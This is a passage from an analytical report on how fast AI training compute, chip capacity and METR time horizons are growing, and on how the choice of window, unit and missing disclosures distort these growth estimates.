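| 6.9x | Frontier models to June 2020 | 6.7 | 27 |
| Epoch AI's estimates | | 2 | 5 |

The 4x to 5x range fits both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra well, but Epoch AI chose it after seeing them. Two models among 333 hardly change a fitted slope, so hindsight had more effect on the choice of range. The data to June 2020 supported two very different rates and gave no obvious reason to choose between them. A forecaster in 2020 who wanted to predict the largest model would naturally have used the frontier rate, which would have given a forecast 3.3 times too high for GPT-4 and more than five times too high for Gemini Ultra.

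Epoch AI judged that a projection from the earlier rates would still have been reasonably consistent with the outcome, and both models do fall between the two forecasts. But the forecasts for GPT-4 differ by a factor of more than eight, or about a year and a half of growth at 4x a year. Starting from GPT-3 also made the projection fit better. GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute as any earlier model in the later list, apart from the AlphaGo models at their old values, so a forecast from the second-largest model would have been lower.

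The pre-2020 rates also cast some doubt on the claim that a single trend had held. For notable models, the estimate rose from 3.2x to 4.1x when Epoch AI added the next four years, and the two intervals barely overlap even though the second fit includes all the data from the first. For frontier models, the estimate fell from 6.9x to 5.3x. Compute growth seems to have sped up for typical models and slowed for the largest, perhaps because language models were moving from the small end of the list to the large end. The 27-month window was too short to reveal either change.

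A later rate from the same database, such as 4.7x a year from 428 models, may also differ from 4.1x partly because the criteria for the list have changed. The 2024 analysis counted a paper as highly cited if it had more than 1,000 citations. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the threshold is now 5,000. The criteria now also select for large models, because a model can qualify if its training cost more than $1 million or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model, whichever is greater.

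Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute also weakens the prediction test. OpenAI has not published the figure, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose compute is estimated from second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. Epoch AI typically labels such estimates "Speculative", which means a 90% range of a factor of 31 either way. For GPT-4 that range runs from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with any growth rate from 1.3x to 15x a year since GPT-3.

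The true uncertainty may be smaller. Lohn divided the $100 million that OpenAI claimed to have spent on GPT-4 by rental prices for Nvidia's A100 chips, and got between 1.4 × 10^25 and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If that calculation is right, compute grew 3.9x to 5.8x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

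## Forecasts of training-run size since 2024

Forecasters can now extend the compute trend well past Gemini Ultra, but the compute of newer models is even less certain than GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives compute growth of 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models, defined as those among the five largest when released. This matches the rate Epoch AI found in 2024 for the largest language models after mid-2020. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x and lists Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

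The table extends GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, from March 2023, at each of these rates.

| Date | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | At 6x a year | Largest published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| September 2026 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 |

Grok 4's training compute almost exactly matches the 4x forecast and is about 40% below the 5x forecast. That shortfall is weak evidence against 5x growth, because a forecast that starts from a record model such as GPT-4 tends to be too high. By September 2026, however, the largest published estimate of training compute was a fifth of the 4x forecast and an eleventh of the 5x forecast.

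The 5x-a-year figure does not show whether growth has slowed since Grok 4. If growth had fallen to 3x a year in July 2025, a line fitted to evenly spaced models from January 2020 to September 2026 would still give 4.8x a year. The dashboard gives the total increase since 2020 as about 10,000-fold, which a line growing 5x a year from January 2020 would reach in September 2025, so the fit may also include few models from 2026.

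### Missing estimates

The published maximum did not grow between July 2025 and September 2026, but developers could have trained larger models without disclosing the details. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable models from 2023 that involved a new training run, but has compute estimates for only 44 of them. The number of models with an estimate each year has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes this mostly to gaps in its data, partly because frontier developers publish fewer details, but says some of the decline may be real.

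The developers of the largest models are the ones who have become more secretive, so the missing models are not a random selection. Random omissions would make the fitted slope less precise but still right on average, while selective ones can bias it. Suppose compute keeps growing 5x a year, with the scatter used in the earlier power calculations. Developers disclose every model in the first year of a two-year window, but only those below the trend line in the second. A line fitted to the disclosed models then shows growth of about 2.9x a year instead of 5x.

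A fit to all notable models can instead overstate recent growth, because the newest part of Epoch AI's list has too few small models. A small academic model may join the list only after other researchers have cited it many times, whereas a very expensive model usually qualifies at once.

Missing values can affect growth estimates even within a single analysis. Epoch AI separately fitted the growth of chip speed (1.41x a year), the number of chips (1.69x) and training time (1.53x), which multiply to 3.65x a year. Among models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.27x a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to different models lacking different figures.

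A database of known models can still put a lower limit on growth, because an undisclosed run can only raise the true maximum. If the estimate for Grok 4 is right and GPT-4 was the largest run of its time, the maximum grew at least 4x a year up to July 2025. The limit falls each month that no higher estimate appears, and it had reached 2.5x a year by September 2026 and 2.4x by December.

The limit also depends heavily on the size of one xAI training run, which is uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some observers suggest that the run may have reached 10^27 FLOP, which the article calls dubious, while other estimates are closer to 10^26. The higher value would imply that training compute grew 5.3x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and the lower value only 2.0x.

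For some models whose training compute is undisclosed, researchers can give only a range. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used an 80% range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the language model GPT-4o, and 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for the video generator Sora Turbo. These ranges are too wide to reveal a change in the trend's slope over a year or two, but they do show that neither model was close to 10^27 FLOP.

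Deciding whether a model's training compute exceeds a threshold takes less information than estimating the exact amount. To find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched benchmark results for scores at least as high as those of the weaker models known to exceed that threshold. This method can miss a large model that performs badly, and it can flag a smaller one trained unusually efficiently.

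### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Some departures from the trend have causes other than secrecy. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last.

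Epoch AI attributes the drop to a change in how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and in post-training, developers refine its skills and behaviour. Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found much better post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These methods let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

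Epoch AI thinks that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare while competitors such as Anthropic had better coding models. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably still used more total compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

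Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI training, at the start of 2025. He estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and said that tying up that much of the company's capacity for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

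Increasing training compute 100-fold with each GPT generation, as in the past, would have required faster growth than the trend. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so a 100-fold increase would have meant growth of 6.7x a year. A 100-fold increase every two years takes ten times as much computing capacity each year, which You considered unrealistic, but You thought one every three years might be feasible.

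GPT-5 illustrates why forecasters need to distinguish the largest models from the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute. That is growth of less than 1.6x a year, while the largest runs grew about 5x. According to Epoch AI, some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

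Epoch AI expected this slowdown to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and that growth would return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". It warned that a shortage of text for pre-training or of suitable tasks for post-training might prevent this.

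### The size of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. The technology writer Siegler quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as saying that the company had never pre-trained on that many GPUs at the site. If "largest" refers to compute, Epoch AI was right that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

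It is still unclear whether growth has returned to the trend, because OpenAI gave no figure in FLOP. The ten newest posts in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, up to 3 December 2026, include a test of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but no new estimate of a training run's size.

The hardware allows a rough calculation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 or more of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days but names no source for it. A chip of this type can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers. In its projections, Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve between 20% and 60% of a chip's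 peak speed. For a run of 100 days at 40% of the 16-bit speed, the result is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 = 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Other assumptions give a wide range:

| Days | Share of peak speed | Number format | Astra's compute (FLOP) | Growth a year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20% | 16-bit | 3.9 × 10^26 | 2.3x |
| 100 | 40% | 16-bit | 8.6 × 10^26 | 2.9x |
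| 120 | 60% | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.5x |
| 120 | 60% | 8-bit | 3.1 × 10^27 | 4.2x |

Only the last row exceeds the 4x forecast of 2.6 × 10^27 for September 2026, and no row reaches the 5x forecast. Under the second row's assumptions, OpenAI would have needed about ten months to reach the 4x line and 21 months to reach the 5x line. This suggests that the size of OpenAI's largest run has grown by less than 5x a year since GPT-4.

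However, the number of chips is only a minimum, and the reported training time may be wrong or leave out post-training. Another company may also have completed a larger run, so the calculation is better evidence about OpenAI than about the frontier as a whole.

The reports also contain the kind of unit confusion that affected estimates of AlphaStar's compute. The headline of the PC Gamer article refers to 100,000 GPUs, but the text refers to 100,000 server racks of 72 GPUs each. The rack figure is impossible, because at the 140 kilowatts per rack that Infobae gives, 100,000 racks would draw 14 gigawatts, and the largest AI data centres are only approaching one.

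Huang expects the next run to use 400,000 GPUs. Under the assumptions in the table's second row, a run of that size would take 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The 5x line from GPT-4 passed that level in May 2026, and the 4x line reaches it in December 2026.

### The economic limit on longer runs

Knowing why compute has grown can give earlier warning of a slowdown than a short window of data can. Compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models with known training times and found that run length had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

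Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile, because chips and training methods keep improving. A developer who starts later can use better ones. Suppose the finishing date is fixed, and the chips and methods available to a developer improve at a combined exponential rate g. A developer who starts T years before the finish has to use chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(gT) than those available at the end. The value of the run is then proportional to

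T × e^(−gT)

Lengthening the run raises the first term and lowers the second. Their product is largest when T = 1/g.

In Epoch AI's central estimates, better methods triple the value of a given amount of compute each year, and chips provide 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. These give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI reports the same median, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Progress in training methods is the main uncertainty. The formula gives 12 months if methods improve only 2x a year and less than six months if they improve 6x.

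On this trend, training runs would reach their maximum length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and no other source of growth made up for it, overall compute growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x (5/1.4). Over five years, compute would grow 580-fold instead of 3,125-fold.

With eight models a year and the scatter used earlier, detecting a fall in growth from 5x to 3.6x in a recent window with 80% power would take about four and a half years. A slowdown that began in May 2027 might not be detectable until late 2031. Records of how long each run lasted would show much sooner that one source of growth had ended.

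Developers could make up for the limit by adding chips more quickly or by spreading one run across several data centres. Their chip supply could also grow faster than the world's for a while, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. But once frontier developers had taken most of the world's AI compute, growth at the same rate would require faster construction worldwide.

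Longer runs also probably do not explain much of the recent growth in the largest training runs. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI used about 100 days as typical of both GPT-4 and Grok-3. The reported time for Astra is 90 to 120 days, whereas the 1.4x trend implies nearly seven months by September 2026. In its projection of model counts, Epoch AI assumed that the length of the largest run would initially grow only about 13% a year. Removing that 13% would lower the 5x growth rate to 4.4x, whereas removing 1.4x would lower it to 3.6x. Because these runs are short, OpenAI could also use more compute by training for longer on the same chips.

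### Scoring forecasts made in 2025

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The first such model in its data was Grok-3, from February 2025. The median projection was 10 models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, the conservative scenario gave about 10 models and the aggressive one about 80. Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of the largest training run at 4.6x a year, then distributed other models below it according to the historical spread of sizes.

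Neither Epoch AI's dashboard nor its summary of findings gives a current count to compare with the projected 30 models. The projection also depends on disclosure, because it extends the number of models with compute estimates. If developers trained enough models to yield 30 estimates at the 2023 rate of 63%, but only 40% had estimates, the count would be 19. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, so a tally of product releases would be too high.

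Even an accurate count would be a poor test of how fast the largest run is growing, because in the early years of the projection the count depends heavily on how many models come close to the largest one. Thirty models could mean that the largest run had grown quickly, or that many companies had reached a similar size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP and projects 103 to 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

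Epoch AI also projected that models above 10^27 FLOP would appear about a year after the first above 10^26, or around early 2026. No published Epoch AI estimate had reached that level by September 2026. Based on the available evidence, this part of the projection was too high, although an undisclosed run could have made it correct.

Before GPT-5's release, a commenter on the prediction-market question *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* forecast about 10^27 FLOP. The commenter started from an Epoch AI estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, and assumed a doubling time of about five months and a GPT-5 release four to seven months after Grok-3. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, and judged that GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5. If cost is a fair guide to compute, GPT-5 used less than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the forecast was at least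 double the actual figure.

The commenter had applied the growth rate of the largest training runs to one company's next product. Grok-3 was also a high starting point. The record training-run size grew 5.1x a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3 but only 4.0x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, because it barely rose in the five months between the two xAI models.

You made a forecast in the other direction, telling Transformer in 2025 that no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would appear until 2027. No published estimate contradicts this, but Astra might. Its 100,000 chips have about the same 16-bit speed as 250,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, which exceeds the minimum of 200,000 GPUs that You gave for such a run. The rough estimates of Astra's compute fall on both sides of 10^27, so the forecast could already be wrong, but no one outside OpenAI could show it.

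## Changing the unit in which compute is counted

Developers keep the size of their training runs secret, but chip makers report revenue, and some AI companies disclose their spending or the power capacity of their data centres. Forecasters can track these figures instead, although the growth rate depends on which one they choose. The table gives rates that Epoch AI published in 2026.

| Quantity | Unit | Period | Growth a year |
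|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter | H100-equivalents | 2023 | About 6x |
| Chips sold each quarter | H100-equivalents | Since 2024 | 2.5x |
| World's stock of AI chips | H100-equivalents | 2025 | 3x |
| All AI chips sold to date | 8-bit operations a second | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6x |
| All AI chips sold to date | Agentic inference capacity | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6x |
| Largest single data centre | H100-equivalents | Since August 2024 | 3.3x |
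| OpenAI's data centres | Gigawatts | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3x |
| OpenAI's data centres | H100-equivalents | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4x |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Dollars | 2023 to late 2026 | 4x |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Dollars | 2025 to 2026 (planned) | 3x |
| Frontier language models | FLOP per training run | Since 2020 | 5x |

An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. These rates can all be right, because they describe different things over different periods. For example, the 2.5x in the second row doesn't show that the 5x in the last row has halved, because the first figure is for chip sales and the second is for training runs.

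### Sales and the installed total

The chips sold in a year are a flow, and all the chips sold so far are a stock. In an invented example, sales grow 6x in one year and 2.5x a year after that:

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Installed total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6x | 7 | 7x |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5x | 22 | 3.1x |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 59.5 | 2.7x |
| 5 | 93.75 | 2.5x | 153.25 | 2.6x |

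The total's growth factor is 1 plus this year's sales divided by last year's total, so in year 3 it is 1 + 15/7, or 3.1. The total keeps growing faster than sales for several years because it is small compared with what buyers are adding to it. Even if sales had stayed at 15 in year 4, the total would have grown by a factor of 1.7. A break in the sales trend therefore appears later and less sharply in the installed total.

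A slope fitted to the cumulative total also looks more precise than it is, because an overestimate of sales in year 2 stays in every later total.

The sales table that Epoch AI released in January 2026 shows the same gap in real data. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, quarterly sales grew 2.9x, while the cumulative total grew 3.3x.

Not every chip in the cumulative total is running. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay shifts a steady trend later without changing its growth rate, but a shrinking delay adds growth that doesn't come from chip sales. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. If the whole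 industry went from a one-quarter delay to none, operating capacity would rise by 25% with no additional sales.

### The slowdown in chip sales

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the quarterly sales figure had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. By October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You) gave 2.5x a year since 2024. The starting date explains most of the difference, because the first estimate includes the surge of 2023. A line fitted to the January table from 2024 onwards gives 2.7x.

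That table also ends with a partial quarter, because it includes Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October 2025, less than a month into the fourth quarter. Fitting a line to the complete quarters from the second quarter of 2022 onward gives growth of 3.9x a year. Including the partial quarter as if it were a full one lowers this to 3.4x, close to the published 3.3x.

The set of manufacturers in the table also changes, because figures for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start only in 2024. Epoch AI expected this to have little effect on the growth rate, since these companies accounted for less than 10% of production as of early 2024. Their share of the cumulative total was 9%, but Epoch AI fitted its trend to quarterly sales, and they accounted for 25% of sales in the first quarter of 2024. Leaving them out of every quarter lowers the growth rate from 3.9x to 3.6x.

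Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Such lulls are normal, as performance per dollar shows. It has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, but it barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth measured over a recent window shorter than one chip generation therefore mostly reflects where the industry is in its product cycle.

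### Dollars, gigawatts and H100-equivalents

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4x a year and OpenAI's at 3x. Both companies rent most of their chips, so their bills cover all the capacity they use, old and new. Their spending therefore tracks the total stock of chips they use rather than the number of new chips they add.

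Changes in price also affect a spending series. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A company that tripled its spending while prices rose that much could rent only about 2.3 times as many hours on the same kind of chip. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity in xAI's data centres, possibly at a large premium. Such a premium would make its spending grow faster than its compute.

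Measuring compute in electrical power avoids the problem of prices but misses improvements in chips. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Power grew 3.1x a year and H100e 4.1x, which implies that speed per watt improved by about a third each year. Epoch AI calculated the H100e figures from the power figures and an assumed mix of chips, so they do not independently confirm the growth.

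In Epoch AI's sales table, an older A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and a Blackwell-generation B200 as 2.5. Counting chips without these weights would understate growth whenever buyers move to faster models. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total H100e doubled. But the weights measure only peak speed, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it has more and faster memory.

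### Numerical precision

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. According to a handbook from the hosting company Baseten, halving the number of bits generally doubles the operations per second. The gain can be larger when the chip has special circuits for the shorter format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on such circuits is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

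Chip makers tend to advertise speed in a chip's fastest number format, and that format has come to use fewer bits over time. NVIDIA quotes up to 50 petaflop/s for Rubin on 4-bit numbers, a figure that also assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The H100 reaches about 1 petaflop/s on 16-bit numbers. Going from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of four in that 50-fold gap. If speed at a fixed precision grows 1.5x a year and the advertised format goes from 16 to 4 bits over four years, the advertised speed grows 2.1x a year.

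Measuring the compute of a training run has the same problem, because FLOP counts treat a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same chips, for the same number of days, can record twice as many FLOP. The extra operations are real but less precise, and the switch adds a level shift to the series.

### What counts as training

Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts, so leaving post-training out of the total can now give a misleading growth rate. Suppose pre-training takes 100, 200 and 400 units of compute in three successive years, and reinforcement learning takes 1, 30 and 400. Pre-training doubles each year, while the combined total grows 2.3x and then 3.5x. An analyst who starts including reinforcement learning only in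 the third year will record 4x growth that year.

The analyst also has to decide which parts of reinforcement learning to count. Much of its compute goes into generating attempts for the model to learn from, which resemble the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. An analyst who excludes those games but includes a recent language model's attempts has changed the definition partway through the series.

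Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference, the running of finished models for users. R&D had a larger share in 2024. If that share fell from 60% to 50% while total compute grew 4x, R&D compute grew only 3.3x.

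The compute used in a company's largest training run can't grow faster than the company's total computing capacity forever. If the run grew 5x a year and capacity grew 4x, after five years the run would need about three times as large a share of that capacity, unless it also lasted longer.

### The Inference Performance Index

A chip's peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many users it can serve. A language model generates one token, a short piece of text, at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters and stored results for the earlier text from memory. If the reading takes 8 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 2, and the chip does both at once, each step lasts 8 milliseconds. Doubling the memory speed would cut that to 4 milliseconds, but faster arithmetic would not shorten it.

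Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (November 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. Each request in the standard workload has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. A chip's score depends on its arithmetic speed, memory, links to other chips and support for low-precision numbers.

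On this index, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, counts as eight H200s, compared with about 2.5 on peak speed. Blackwell chips provided half the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, but 73% of the inference capacity. Per unit of peak speed, they therefore provided 2.7 times as much inference capacity as the other chips.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found much faster growth than the 2.6× for 8-bit compute, mainly because of the switch to Blackwell. An index that depends on memory could instead have grown more slowly than FLOP/s in the years covered by Epoch AI's older hardware study, when arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years but memory speed doubled only every 4.1 years.

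Forecasters should not extend the 4.6x growth in the total stock of inference capacity, because additions to the stock are growing more slowly. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier. If yearly additions also grow 3.3x, the stock will grow about 3.6x over the next year. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, partly because moving from GB300 to the Rubin generation multiplies inference capacity per chip by about 2.2, compared with 8 for the move from H200 to GB300.

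The 90% interval for the 4.6x, from 4.2x to 5.1x, reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type manufacturers shipped. It does not account for the choice of workload, and shorter requests would give memory less weight. The index also leaves out how well software uses each chip. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput. An equal shortfall on every chip would not affect the growth rate. But if the H200 reached its full calculated throughput, a GB300 would be worth only four H200s, and the 4.6x would be too high.

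### Measuring the overlap in both units

A stitched series joins measurements made in different units. Before treating a change in its slope as real, the analyst should measure the same chips in both units over the same dates and plot the logarithm of the ratio. A single conversion factor repairs the join only if the ratio stays constant.

This check needs less data than estimating growth. A mistake in the number of chips changes the totals in both units by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio. If the new unit depends only on published specifications, the analyst can calculate it for older chips and extend the period covered by both units.

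If a forecaster measured the stock of chips in 8-bit operations until mid-2025 and then switched to the inference index, the series would grow 4.6x in the following year. Measured in 8-bit operations, the same stock grew 2.6x, so the difference comes from the change of unit. The shift in what chips can do for agentic work may be real, but it is not faster growth in 8-bit computing power.

The slowdown in chip sales after 2023 appears in both H100 equivalents (H100e) and dollars. Growth in H100e fell from about 6x to 2.5x a year. Nvidia's AI revenue more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew about 70% a year. Revenue doesn't depend on the choice of reference chip, so the H100e conversion cannot have created the slowdown.

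## METR's time horizon and the choice of starting year

Unlike compute, which is measured in FLOP, the abilities of AI systems have no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them in human working time. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates equal growth of 3.6x, 6.9x and 17x a year. They differ partly because of the choice of starting year and partly because METR changed the tasks it uses.

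### From human times to a growth rate

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR first sets the length of each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours.

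Each model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 60-minute horizon and a β of 1 would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

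The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original 2025 time horizon paper, warns of this in a note for METR.

In the last step, METR fits a log-linear trend to the horizons by release date, using the models that were the best at their release. The fit treats each horizon as exact, although Kwa puts the usual uncertainty at a factor of about 2 in either direction.

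Some choices in the method shift the whole trend line without changing its slope. Using the arithmetic mean of human times would raise estimated task lengths by about 25% on average, according to Kwa, and would raise all horizons by a similar proportion. The type of task has a much larger effect. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both horizons doubled every 196 days, the one for screen tasks would be about three years behind.

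### When the horizon reaches a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings (log₂(167/12)). The table gives the resulting dates for each growth rate, and for each end of the interval.

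| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours, the fastest and slowest rates give dates 13 months apart. At the slowest rate, the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's time horizon alone gives a two-year range of dates.

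All these forecasts start from the latest value, which was already well above the long-run trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Doubling every 196 days from that point would have given 3.4 hours by February 2026 and a month of work by February 2029. Opus 4.6 was about a year ahead of that projection, so even a forecaster who keeps the 196-day rate has to decide whether the lead will last.

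### The flat year after GPT-4

The starting year matters so much because the horizon hardly grew for more than a year after GPT-4. In METR's January data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version has 3.6, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, has about 5. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-4 would have given nearly 16 minutes by then.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. From GPT-4o, the horizon doubled six times in 560 days, or once every 93 days. From GPT-4, it doubled 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days. Starting the window 14 months earlier adds only half a doubling. A window starting in 2024 therefore leaves out the flat period but includes all of the recovery from it.

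The models since 2023 are consistent with the long-run doubling time of 196 days on METR's original tasks, but not on the tasks it introduced in January 2026. METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with the original tasks (95% interval 129 to 211 days) and 131 days with the newer ones (107 to 161 days).

### The old tasks and the new ones

METR calls the original set of tasks TH1 and its replacement TH1.1. To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed and updated tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR ran some models on both sets.

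| Model | Released | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
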